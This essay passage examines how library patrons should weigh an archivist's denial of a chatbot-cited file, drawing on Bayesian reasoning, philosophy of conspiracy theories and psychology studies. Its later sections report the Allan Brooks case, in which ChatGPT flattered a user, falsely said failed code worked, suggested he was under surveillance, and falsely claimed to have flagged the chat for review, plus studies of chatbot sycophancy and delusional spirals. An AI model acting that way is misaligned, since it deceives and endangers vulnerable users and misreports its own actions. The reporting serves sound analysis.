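Prior distrust of the archive multiplies the effect. If the user initially gives "withheld" a 5% probability instead of 0.5%, "withheld" and "fabricated" each end at about 33%. But if this distrustful user had only 50% trust in the chatbot, "withheld" would end at 4.7%, about the same as for a user who trusts the archive and has 95% trust in the chatbot. Too much trust in the chatbot can therefore raise suspicion as much as a tenfold increase in prior distrust of the archive.

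Distrust also makes the denial less persuasive. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then no evidence that the bears stayed away, because it would be clean either way. The distrustful user partly suspects that the archivist would deny the file existed even if it did. After the denial, this user still thinks it 67% likely that the file exists, compared with 54% for the user who trusts both the chatbot and the archive.

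On these numbers, suspicion is easier to justify than belief. None of the three users has good reason to conclude that the archive is hiding the file, since even the distrustful one should think it twice as likely that something else happened. The *cover-up explanation* is the auxiliary hypothesis that an expert denies a claim because the expert or institution is concealing the truth. A user who leaves convinced of it has either gone beyond the evidence or arrived with much more distrust than the distrustful user here.

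### Records that archives lawfully keep closed

Patrons who say that archives keep some records from the public are right. Archives can do so lawfully, so nobody should rule out that a missing record has been withheld. The United States, for example, keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years, and archives elsewhere close medical files or papers whose donors asked for a delay.

But archives can close a file without denying that it exists, and they often list closed files in their catalogues with their opening dates. If even confirming that a record exists would reveal something private, officials can decline to answer. In reply to a May 2018 request for records about a named man, the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, said it had searched its consumer complaints and found nothing. It invited the requester to send more information if she still believed there was something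 to find. On investigations, it said it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of any records", and that any such records would be exempt from disclosure.

The SEC is a regulator, not an archive, but its letter shows how an institution can keep a secret without lying. The worked example assumed that staff withholding a file would always deny having it. If they instead admitted half the time that the file was closed, the user who trusts both the chatbot and the archive would end up putting "withheld" at 2.3% instead of 4.6%. An archive that says more openly what it keeps closed gives its users less reason to read "we have no such file" as "we won't show you".

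### Blaming the search instead of the belief

Scientists also have to decide what to blame when a prediction fails. By 1845 astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and calculated that an unseen planet could be pulling Uranus off course. Observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

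In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) argues that auxiliary hypotheses are a normal part of good reasoning, although they can also protect false beliefs. Evidence seldom contradicts one belief on its own. A failed search contradicts the combination of two beliefs, that the record exists and that the search would have found it. At least one must be wrong, but the failed search alone doesn't show which.

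Bayes' rule divides the blame between them. Let h be the probability that the file exists and a the probability that the search would find it if it did. Gershman takes the following result from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

h after the failed search = h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × h)

With h at 0.9, this gives the 8% for books (a = 0.99) and the 73% for archive files (a = 0.7). Someone who is very sure the file exists and less sure the search would find it will mostly blame the search. This follows from the rule, though it may look like stubbornness to an archivist.

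Gershman also argues that people favour a small number of auxiliary hypotheses that would have made the evidence certain, and dislike appeals to chance. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time, and inferred that something hidden was blocking it. If adults reason about archives in the same way, they may find "she is hiding it" more satisfying than "she happened to miss it", because concealment would make the denial certain, while carelessness would make it only possible. Gershman speculates that people with an especially strong preference for such explanations may find conspiracy theories more plausible.

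The same approach can explain why people sometimes become surer of a belief after reading evidence against it. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. A reader who already suspects researchers of slanting their results can treat an unwelcome study as further evidence of slant, much as the distrustful user treats the archivist's denial. This reaction need not be irrational, though psychologists long took it to be.

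### Whether people reason this way

Library patrons do not calculate probabilities, and Gershman acknowledges that people "almost surely do not" follow Bayes' rule exactly. In experiments, people generally consider both their earlier opinion and the new evidence, but often give one too much weight. Gershman claims only that stubborn belief is not in itself proof of bad reasoning.

People may also keep a belief because they want it to be true. Gershman describes a study in which participants ranked their own intelligence and looks and then received feedback. They followed Bayes' rule fairly well when the news was good but discounted bad news. Those who expected to rank near the bottom would even pay not to find out. A student whose essay depends on an invented article has a similar reason to doubt the librarian. Gershman offers another explanation, that the participants may have doubted whether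 the bad feedback was valid, which would make their response more reasonable. The study does not show which explanation is right, and both could be true of the same person.

An experiment by Gershman and his colleagues gives his account some direct support. Participants chose between two mines to find gold. Some were told that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold, but nobody knew when this happened. People who had heard about the bandit learned less from finding rocks than from finding gold, and the pattern reversed for those who had heard about the tycoon. Participants apparently discounted results that somebody might have tampered with, as a Bayesian reasoner would. However, the experimenters had told them about the tampering, whereas a patron has to judge how likely an archivist is to lie.

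Critics also complain that a Bayesian can explain any behaviour by choosing suitable starting probabilities. That criticism would be fair if someone used the three imaginary users to explain what real patrons do. Gershman answers that researchers can measure a person's starting opinions separately, and Bayes' rule then allows only one result. He adds that nobody has yet tested his account of auxiliary hypotheses systematically in this way. Until somebody does, the worked examples are more useful for judging a patron's reasoning than for describing it. A patron who raises "withheld" from 0.5% to 60% after one denial has made a mistake, whatever caused it.

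Gershman argues that attacking someone's main belief directly tends to fail, and that it works better to address the auxiliary hypotheses that protect it. This advice does not depend on people being good Bayesians. An archivist who simply repeats that the file does not exist gives the user no new reason to prefer "fabricated" to "withheld". She could instead give a reason the user can check, such as that the archive has never used reference numbers of the form the chatbot gave. Suppose, again for illustration, that invented references have the wrong form half the time and genuine ones only 1% of the time. The probability of "withheld" would then fall from 4.6% to 0.2% for the user who trusted both the chatbot and the archive, and from 33% to about 2% for the one who distrusted the archive from the start.

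## When belief in a cover-up stops answering to evidence

A patron who suspects an archive of hiding a file may be reasoning well. Archives keep some files closed, and a surprising denial should make him think concealment somewhat more likely. But if he would explain every further denial as part of the same concealment, nothing an archivist found could change his mind. Some philosophers think this is the characteristic fault of conspiracy theories. Others think people can protect any belief this way, and the two sides do not agree on what a conspiracy theory is.

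### What counts as a conspiracy theory

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event in which a fairly small group of people, acting in secret, play an important causal part. Philosophers call such a definition *minimal* because it leaves open whether the explanation is true or reasonable. The accepted history of Watergate is a conspiracy theory in this sense, and so is the accepted history of the 11 September attacks, which al-Qaeda planned in secret. An archivist who hides a letter on her own is not conspiring because, as Keeley notes, a conspiracy takes more than one person.

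Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, thinks such a broad definition misses what worries people, which is that believers seem able to dismiss any counter-evidence. She defines a conspiracy theory as a *self-insulating belief* in a conspiracy, meaning that no counter-evidence would lead the believer to give it up. In symbols, P(C | E) = P(C), where C is the conspiracy and E is any counter-evidence the person could meet in normal circumstances. This excludes evidence that would require time travel or mind-reading. The believer must also use the conspiracy itself to dismiss the evidence. If someone believes that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding this, but would doubt it after acupuncture failed to treat a case of flu, the belief is not a conspiracy theory in Napolitano's sense.

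Duetz (2022), in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, replies that a theory is distinct from a person's belief in it. Duetz imagines Koos, modelled on a real former follower of QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. Koos explains away all objections for two years, but then inconsistencies in the theory begin to trouble him and he changes his mind. Duetz argues that, by Napolitano's definition, Koos never held a conspiracy theory, because evidence eventually changed his mind. Yet people would call QAnon a conspiracy theory no matter who believed it or how. Duetz adds that researchers who study only people who cannot be persuaded will miss what persuades the rest.

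I doubt that Koos never held a conspiracy theory, because he may have been immovable in the first year and less so in the second. But Duetz is right about how people use the term. It seems best to use "conspiracy theory" for the explanation and "self-insulating belief" for the condition Napolitano describes, which can occur whatever it is called.

At first, the patron believes only that a letter exists. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* (2025) describes similar cases, in which people bring in a conspiracy only to explain away contrary evidence. Flat-earthers make a claim about the shape of the planet, and they need conspirators only to explain away photographs of a round Earth. Likewise, the patron has no need for a conspiracy until the archivist tells him that there is no letter.

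### The argument that nothing can count against a cover-up

Critics often call conspiracy theories "self-sealing". The charge rests on an argument that a believer could also use in self-defence:

1. Conspirators hide evidence of what they have done and plant evidence against it.
2. Anyone who believes in a conspiracy should therefore expect to find evidence missing and to meet evidence against it.
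3. Evidence that a belief leads someone to expect does not count against the belief.
4. So no missing or contrary evidence can count against belief in a conspiracy.

The critic concludes that such a belief is irrational, and the believer that objections can be ignored.

Keeley defends much of this reasoning. He thinks it unfair to demand that a theory be open to refutation when powerful people may be tampering with the evidence. Neutrinos are hard to detect, he says, but they do not try to avoid detection the way Richard Nixon did, or Oliver North, who helped run the secret arms deals of the Iran-Contra affair. An investigator who dropped any theory that the evidence seemed to contradict might have given up on both men too early.

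Napolitano answers that expecting some evidence to mislead does not justify dismissing all of it. She divides a conspiracy theory into a claim about what the conspirators did and a claim about how they are covering it up. If both claims are vague enough ("somebody was behind 9/11 and is hiding the truth"), they fit any evidence but explain nothing. A more specific theory holds that officials had an explosive called nano-thermite planted in the towers' steel beams. If they had, investigators should have found plenty of residue, and their failure to find it counts against the theory. A believer can reply that the investigators are lying too, but then he is changing the theory to fit each new fact.

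Someone who is completely certain could also resist all counter-evidence, since under Bayes' rule no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Napolitano points out that nobody could rationally be that certain of a secret plot.

Keeley says that evidence against a conspiracy can even support it. Napolitano finds it hard to imagine how, which goes slightly too far. For a patron who trusted the chatbot, the archivist's denial makes concealment somewhat more likely, though it makes fabrication more likely by the same factor.

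The patron can also argue in a circle, saying "they deny it because they are hiding it, and I know they are hiding it because they deny it." Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* (2020) gives the example of a statement in the medical journal The Lancet in which scientists said the coronavirus came from wildlife. Someone who believes that a laboratory made the virus as a weapon may read the statement as part of the plot. That is legitimate if they have other evidence of a plot. If the statement is their only evidence, they have to assume the plot exists before they can read the statement as evidence of it.

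### Whether other theories are any different

The main reply to the charge of self-sealing is the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that people can protect any theory from any evidence by changing an auxiliary hypothesis. Le Verrier, for example, protected Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. Clarke (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, calls the thesis a major concern for Napolitano's account. If scientists may keep adding auxiliary hypotheses indefinitely, her critics can ask why conspiracy theorists may not. Clarke's talk set out to find a relevant difference between an appeal to a cover-up and an ordinary auxiliary hypothesis, so the question was still open in July 2026.

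"Self-sealing" is also ambiguous. It can mean that believers resist counter-evidence to some extent, which is true of nearly everyone, or that no evidence could ever move them, which would be a serious fault but may be rare. Duetz objects that Napolitano assumes most believers are self-sealing in the second sense when researchers have yet to find out, and she herself says that only empirical work could settle it. Experiments in which an AI's arguments lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories suggest that many believers can be persuaded.

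Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, offers a more promising test, which looks at what people do after they have explained away evidence against a theory. Astronomers who proposed another planet worked out where it should be and looked for it. Someone who blames a cover-up could look for signs of it too, since hiding things usually leaves traces, such as a gap in a numbered series or a clerk who remembers the file. The fault is using the cover-up to dismiss the evidence and then not looking for any such trace.

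By this test, a physicist who adds an assumption to save a theory and never checks it is also at fault, so critics of the self-sealing charge are right that the fault isn't unique to conspiracy theories. But a cover-up is an unusually convenient assumption, because it can explain anything that anyone says by supposing that the speaker is in on it. Le Verrier's planet, by contrast, could explain the motion of Uranus and little else.

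### The need for ever more conspirators

Keeley thinks bad conspiracy theories go wrong by coming to require too much distrust. His main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. According to one theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms knew about the plot, bungled their attempt to stop it and hid their failure. Keeley grants that this is not absurd, since law-enforcement agencies have covered up incompetence before. But the FBI also investigated and reported no such thing, so a believer has to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the journalists who must have come across the story and kept quiet.

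Each addition makes the theory less likely, because it adds people who might talk. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has a 5% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. Three people would then have an 86% chance of keeping it (0.95³), and fifty people would have an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰).

These figures apply only to people who know the truth. If one archivist secretly deleted a catalogue entry, a dozen colleagues could honestly tell the patron that the letter did not exist. So a patron who suspects one liar does not have to accuse the whole staff. He has to accuse more people only when someone who has separate records or has opened the box also says there is no letter.

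Each source added to the cover-up is also one the believer can no longer trust on other matters. Few people have checked for themselves that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. They rely on scientists, journalists and public bodies, and if all of these are lying about one thing, there is little reason to believe them about anything else. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial. A conspiracy that could fake the deaths of six million people could fake anything, so the denier has no good reason left to believe that the Second World War took place.

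Keeley sets no limit on how much distrust is reasonable. He holds that a theory becomes unacceptable when the scepticism it requires is "more than we can stomach" (quoted in Napolitano). People differ in how much scepticism they can accept, but his point is still useful to a patron, who can ask himself whom he would have to stop believing to keep believing in the letter, and what else he has learned from them.

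Keeley also warns against relying too heavily on facts that the official account leaves unexplained. For example, nobody ever accounted for early news reports that the BATF had received a warning. He argues that even the best theory should not fit all the available data, because some of the data will be wrong. An invented reference can seem like another unexplained fact. A patron may ask why a chatbot would give a box number if there were nothing in the box, and feel that the archivist has not answered him. But language models produce such details whether or not the material exists.

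### Judging theories one by one or as a class

*Particularists* hold that people should judge each conspiracy theory on the evidence for and against it. *Generalists* hold that conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, which counts against each one even before anyone looks at the details. In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) calls particularism the dominant view among philosophers but argues against it.

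The particularists' best argument comes from history. Keeley lists features that people associate with bad conspiracy theories. Such theories contradict an official account, attribute wicked intentions, connect seemingly unrelated events, concern closely guarded secrets and emphasize unexplained facts. He observes that Watergate and Iran-Contra have all these features. Anyone who had used the list to reject theories without examining them would have rejected two true ones.

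Generalists can answer that they never meant to condemn every theory that mentions a conspiracy. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) describe a version of generalism that covers only theories with a further flaw, such as being insulated from counterevidence or contradicting the relevant authorities. They accept the label "generalist" in this sense but now doubt that it is useful. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, defend the distinction against them. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that the current dispute is merely verbal, because each side is right under its own definition of "conspiracy theory".

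Much of it does look verbal, but Noordhof identifies a question that better definitions would not settle. He asks whether anything besides the evidence for and against a theory should affect whether someone believes it. He thinks so, and names four features that make it wrong to believe a conspiracy theory unless strong evidence outweighs them:

- The theory contradicts an official account that has good expert support.
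- It contradicts most of the relevant experts, who reached their views independently.
- Its supporters explain away counter-evidence without looking for new tests.
- It depends on guesses about people's motives, which someone could adjust to fit almost any behaviour.

According to Noordhof, some particularists now accept that features like these can make a theory suspicious, but they insist that only an investigation can show whether the suspicion is deserved. An archivist with a full inbox cannot investigate every enquiry to the same depth, and will sensibly spend less time on a supposed conspiracy between archives than on a possible misfiling. A particularist could accept this as a decision about how to use her time.

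Noordhof blames only people who are at least dimly aware that a theory has these features. He says that someone who hears about a cover-up of vaccine harms from a medical practitioner they trust arguably does nothing wrong by believing it. A person who hears about a suppressed file from a chatbot, and does not know that chatbots invent files, might have a similar excuse. They would lose it once they learned what the archivist had found and why she disagreed.

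### One patron in three stages

The patron who wants the factory inspector's letter from 1923 can move from a reasonable question to a self-insulating belief in a few emails.

**He asks whether the file is restricted.** The archivist has told him that the archive has no such letter, and he wonders whether it might be closed to the public. Archives restrict files openly and under published rules, so his question doesn't imply a conspiracy. He still treats the archivist as a source of information. If she replies that all the inspectors' letters from the 1920s are open, he will accept that this one is not closed.

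**He suspects the archive.** She replies that they are open, and repeats that there is no such letter. He begins to think that she and her colleagues are hiding it. He has moved from asking to suspecting because he now treats her word as something he has to explain rather than as evidence about the letter. This is a conspiracy theory on the minimal account, and probably a false one. But it isn't yet a self-insulating belief if he can name something that would change his mind. He might say that he would give up if the registers of the inspectors' head office, which are in a second archive, had no record of the letter either.

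It also matters why he distrusts her. Napolitano imagines Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If Anna had good reasons to distrust doctors and journalists before the subject came up, she could rationally ignore what they said about vaccines, and Napolitano would not count her belief as a conspiracy theory. Similarly, a patron who knew that this archive had once lied about related papers could reasonably give its denial little weight.

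**He takes the second archive's denial as proof that the two archives are colluding.** The second archive searches its registers and finds no trace of the letter. He had no complaint against this archive when he wrote to it, and it has only disagreed with him since. Napolitano makes the same point about a case in which Anna starts to distrust a source only because it contradicts her. If he would treat any further denial the same way, his suspicion has become self-insulation.

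His mistake is one of logic as well as temperament. Before he writes to the second archive, his confidence that the letter exists should be an average of what it would be after each possible answer:

P(letter) = P(letter | yes) × P(yes) + P(letter | no) × P(no)

If a "yes" would make him more confident, a "no" has to make him less confident, because his expected confidence after the reply must equal his confidence now. So he cannot reasonably treat both replies as support for his belief.

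After one denial, the patron with high trust in both the chatbot and the archive should put concealment at 4.6% and fabrication at 46%. Suppose the registers would show a genuine letter half the time, and he began by giving collusion between the archives a probability of 0.2%. After the second denial, collusion rises to 0.3%, because colluding archivists would certainly have denied the letter. But concealment of any kind falls to 3.3%, and fabrication rises to 63%. The patron has noticed that collusion became slightly more likely but overlooked that concealment as a whole became less likely.

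If the second archive had merely consulted the first archive's catalogue, its answer would tell him almost nothing, about collusion or anything else.

An archivist cannot tell from one angry email whether a patron has reached this last stage, because someone who writes "you're all in it together" may calm down the next day. She would learn more by asking what evidence would convince him that the letter does not exist. If he can name some, it may be worth looking for.

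### Who believes conspiracy theories

Psychologists have mostly studied belief in conspiracies by governments, companies and other powerful groups. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants to test whether people turn to conspiracy theories when their need to feel informed, secure or valued goes unmet. The correlations below come from that analysis and from earlier meta-analyses it cites, except those for mistrust and credulity, which come from *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, a survey of about 700 people. A correlation (r) of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

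| What goes with stronger conspiracy belief | r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the world as dangerous | .39 | Earlier meta-analysis |
| Believing that one's group is superior and unappreciated | .34 | Earlier meta-analyses |
| Mistrust of what other people say | .30 | Survey |
| Credulity | .23 | Survey |
| Unmet need for security | .16 | Biddlestone and colleagues |
| Unmet need to feel valued | .16 | Biddlestone and colleagues |
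| Unmet need to feel informed | .14 | Biddlestone and colleagues |

The three needs matter less than the popular image of the conspiracy theorist suggests. A correlation of .16 accounts for under 3% of the differences between people (0.16² ≈ 0.026). When experimenters tried to induce an unmet need, the effects were about half as large, so part of the correlation may have other causes. Results also varied so much between studies that Biddlestone and colleagues would not be surprised if a future study found the opposite.

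*Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs*, a small meta-analysis, found that people who feel unfairly worse off than others are somewhat more likely to believe specific conspiracy theories, partly because of the negative emotions this feeling brings. Such grievance probably helps explain why some people used Grok's mistakes to accuse newspapers of faking hunger in Gaza. It has little to do with someone who wants a letter from a factory inspector and may have no grievance against archives until one tells him that the letter does not exist.

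The findings about thinking and knowledge are more relevant to him. Biddlestone and colleagues grouped several measures under the need to feel informed. Of these, poor reasoning ability had a fairly strong relationship with conspiracy belief, relying on intuition and feeling uncertain had weaker ones, and wanting clear, settled answers had hardly any (r = .09 once the researchers removed a few outliers). If that holds for library patrons, those who most want a definite answer are not much more likely than others to conclude there was a cover-up.

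The results for mistrust and credulity fit the patron best. Both are associated with conspiracy belief, and someone who believes a chatbot too easily and an archivist too reluctantly shows both. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* also found that credulous people did slightly worse on a test of analytical thinking (r = −.12), while mistrustful people did neither better nor worse. Teaching people to check a chatbot's answers might therefore help the credulous but do little for those who already distrust archives. However, the survey measured people's general attitudes to what others tell them, and these correlations don't show how often one person is both credulous and mistrustful.

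Conspiracy belief also changes slowly. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites earlier research in which people answered the same questions in seven monthly surveys. About 91% of the variation was between people, and only about 9% was within the same person from month to month. A patron who accuses an archive of a plot after two emails was therefore probably inclined to suspect plots before he asked a chatbot about the letter. The invented reference may have given him something new to be suspicious about, but it is less likely to have made him a suspicious person. Someone with no such inclination could still come to believe that one archivist was lying to him, and surveys about government plots would not detect that belief.

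## Chatbots that supply the cover-up story

The chatbot told the patron only that the factory inspector's letter existed, and he thought of a cover-up himself to explain why an archivist might deny it. A chatbot can also supply that explanation, by telling a user that experts are ignoring or suppressing what the two of them have found. Grok came close to this when it described a correct caption from Gaza as consistent with propaganda tactics.

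It matters whether the user or the chatbot first suggests a cover-up. People who come up with one unprompted were probably already inclined to suspect plots, whereas a chatbot can suggest one to anybody. A transcript will often show who raised the idea first, but sometimes the user voices a vague worry and the chatbot turns it into a definite claim.

### Allan Brooks and the experts who did not reply

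Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, had no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT about the number. He said mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Milton reports in *Man vs. Machine* (2026) that ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil" after only 36 messages.

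Over the following days they developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed mathematics in which numbers change over time. Brooks had not finished high school and could not judge it. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, found that ChatGPT wrote real programs to break encryption with the theory and, when they made little progress, falsely claimed that they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the newspaper and found neither convincing.

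If the theory could break encryption, banks and governments were in danger. ChatGPT told Brooks to warn them and drafted the messages. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and several cryptographers, and almost nobody answered. The Times mentions one reply, from a mathematician at an American federal agency who asked for proof. Milton describes a cryptography expert, perhaps the same person, who sent some puzzles and then stopped writing.

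ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. Brooks was the first to wonder whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, but ChatGPT made the worry specific by answering that "real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable". He began to peer through his curtains before going out, and to look for agents when he took his son to school.

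Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. ChatGPT wrote a long message explaining why the brother thought Brooks was deluded and arguing that Brooks wasn't. It added that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil".

By late May ChatGPT was claiming to have decoded a signal from space, and Brooks was writing to astronomers. He could understand a famous one ignoring him, but none of the dozens of junior researchers he wrote to replied either. He had once asked Google's Gemini leading questions about his work, and it had answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. On 24 May he described the work to Gemini again, but this time he asked neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT said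 that it had made the discovery up.

Brooks already doubted the message from space before Gemini gave him the answer, because he reasoned that somebody would have replied by then if it were real. ChatGPT's explanation about serious findings might account for silence from a security agency, but hardly from dozens of young astronomers. Evidence changed his mind within three weeks, so his belief was not self-insulating.

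### What the transcript shows and what the lawsuit alleges

Brooks gave the Times his entire conversation, in which he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also studied the transcript. According to Futurism, he used classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed during its research with MIT. Milton reports that in one stretch of more than 200 messages, the classifiers labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was.

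Even in its confession, ChatGPT falsely and repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for people at OpenAI to review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who had worked at the company for four years, knew of no such function but found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this.

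In November 2025 Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that they cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and that they "designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". The transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but little evidence of why OpenAI designed it as it did. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. The company called the case heartbreaking and said it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

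Experts also disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his heavy cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. One man's transcript cannot show how he would have fared without the chatbot, or how many other users would have followed it as far as he did.

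No expert had told Brooks he was wrong, so he did not side with the AI against an expert's denial. ChatGPT explained away experts' silence and a relative's doubts. A patron with a clear answer from an archivist has better evidence than Brooks had, and that answer should be harder to explain away.

### How a conversation arrives at a cover-up

Sycophancy accounts for the praise. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, told the Times that users tend to rate praise highly. In April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained. Sycophancy can also lead indirectly to a cover-up story. When experts ignore a discovery that a chatbot keeps praising, secrecy is one of the few explanations consistent with the praise.

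The length of the conversation also matters, because a language model predicts its next words from everything said so far. After hundreds of pages about a breakthrough that endangers the world's codes, a message about spies fits better than advice to get some sleep. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on what the scene has established.

To test whether other chatbots would behave the same way, the Times gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they took over. The Times concluded that Gemini changed Brooks's mind because he presented the whole scenario to it at once. But Gemini also had no earlier conversation about the theory the first time he asked, when it compared him to Einstein, so the neutral wording of his second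 question probably helped too.

A story about secrecy also changes how a person interprets experts' silence. Suppose, for illustration, that Brooks thought his theory had a 50% chance of being right when he sent his letters, that a real discovery had a 90% chance of drawing at least one encouraging reply, and that a worthless theory would draw none. Silence should then lower his confidence to 9%. If he instead accepts that experts would probably keep quiet about a real breakthrough, so that it would draw a reply only 10% of the time, the same silence lowers his confidence only to 47%. His only source for that assumption about experts was ChatGPT.

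In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a Gemini model label them and checked a sample by hand. On average, 65% of the chatbots' messages praised or encouraged the user, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

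One of these logs contains a plainer cover-up story than Brooks's. The user, who was discussing AI sentience, cited articles and acquaintances' opinions as evidence against the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

The chatbots seem to have explained away counter-evidence much less often than they gave praise, in about 2.7% of their messages. That figure is shaky, because when the researchers checked 20 messages by hand for this behaviour, most of the annotators found it in none of them. The researchers also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so none of these rates applies to ordinary conversations.

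### When the user says that an expert disagrees

Brooks told ChatGPT what his brother thought, and ChatGPT sided with Brooks. In controlled tests, though, models usually defer to authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a wrong answer attributed to "the verified source". Seven of the eight abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Most changed their answers less often when the wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

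*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also finds that models are generally more likely to give in when the user claims more expertise. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models deferred more to a wrong claim when the prompt cited several authorities instead of one.

If a patron types "the archivist says there is no such letter", the chatbot may therefore retract its claim at once, even if the archivist has missed the letter.

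These tests leave out the conflict in Brooks's exchange. He reported his brother's opinion as something he had to put up with, so agreeing with the brother would have meant disappointing Brooks. Kumar and Chopra have some evidence that models handle deference to a source separately from the pressure to please the user. In three models whose inner workings they could inspect, they identified a pattern of activity associated with deferring to a source and removed it. The models then followed the wrong source about 65 to 80 percentage points less often, but their agreement with users changed much less. Training a model to stop flattering people may therefore leave its deference to sources intact.

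Researchers could test which pressure is stronger with an experiment that none of these three studies included. They would have a model invent a reference, have a user who wants it to be real tell the model that a librarian says it doesn't exist, and count how often the model retracts the reference, defends it or accuses the librarian.

### Warning the user before the expert answers

ChatGPT explained the experts' silence after it had begun. A chatbot could also predict that experts will dismiss the idea before the user has asked any of them. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*. A speaker makes a claim, warns the listener to expect contrary evidence, and suggests that this evidence is misleading or already accounted for. His formula is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p".

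Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that such a warning can make it rational to give later denials less weight. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a listener is justified in believing a speaker's claim, she is also justified in trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence for and against it.
2. The warning is part of that assessment, since it tells her what one piece of evidence is worth.
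3. So if she is justified in believing the claim, she is justified in accepting the warning.
4. When the denial comes, she already expects it and need not change her mind much.

On this view, people who form false beliefs in a cult or an echo chamber may have reasoned well from what they were told. Begby calls the manipulative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming", but he thinks they can also help people make sense of confusing evidence. For example, a doctor might legitimately warn a patient about a misleading website.

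In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) agrees that the technique often persuades people but denies that the warning itself gives them any reason to discount what comes later. He imagines asking a stranger for the time. The stranger says it is two o'clock but warns that others may claim it is four. The listener should now trust the stranger less, because the warning is evidence that other people disagree. If a later denial changes little, it is because the listener should already have allowed for it.

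Suppose a user is 90% sure that a letter exists, and that an archivist is four times as likely to deny that it exists if it doesn't as if it does. Her denial should lower his confidence to 69%. He should make that change when the chatbot predicts the denial if its prediction is reliable, and when she replies if the prediction is no guide to what she will say, but he shouldn't make it twice. His mistake would be to ignore the denial because he expected it, without having lowered his confidence when he first came to expect it.

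Butzer accepts that a listener can sometimes discount later denials, but only if the listener has good reason to think the speaker is a better source than the people who will disagree. A listener can reasonably believe a professor of constitutional law over a stranger in a bar, even if the professor never warned that others would disagree.

Begby replies that preemption works best when the listener has good reason to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Many patrons are in this position because they have used a chatbot for years and have never met the archivist. Butzer answers that the warning still tells the listener that an apparently credible person disagrees, and that she should take this into account at once. He seems right, and the patron also knows at least that the archivist can look in the archive.

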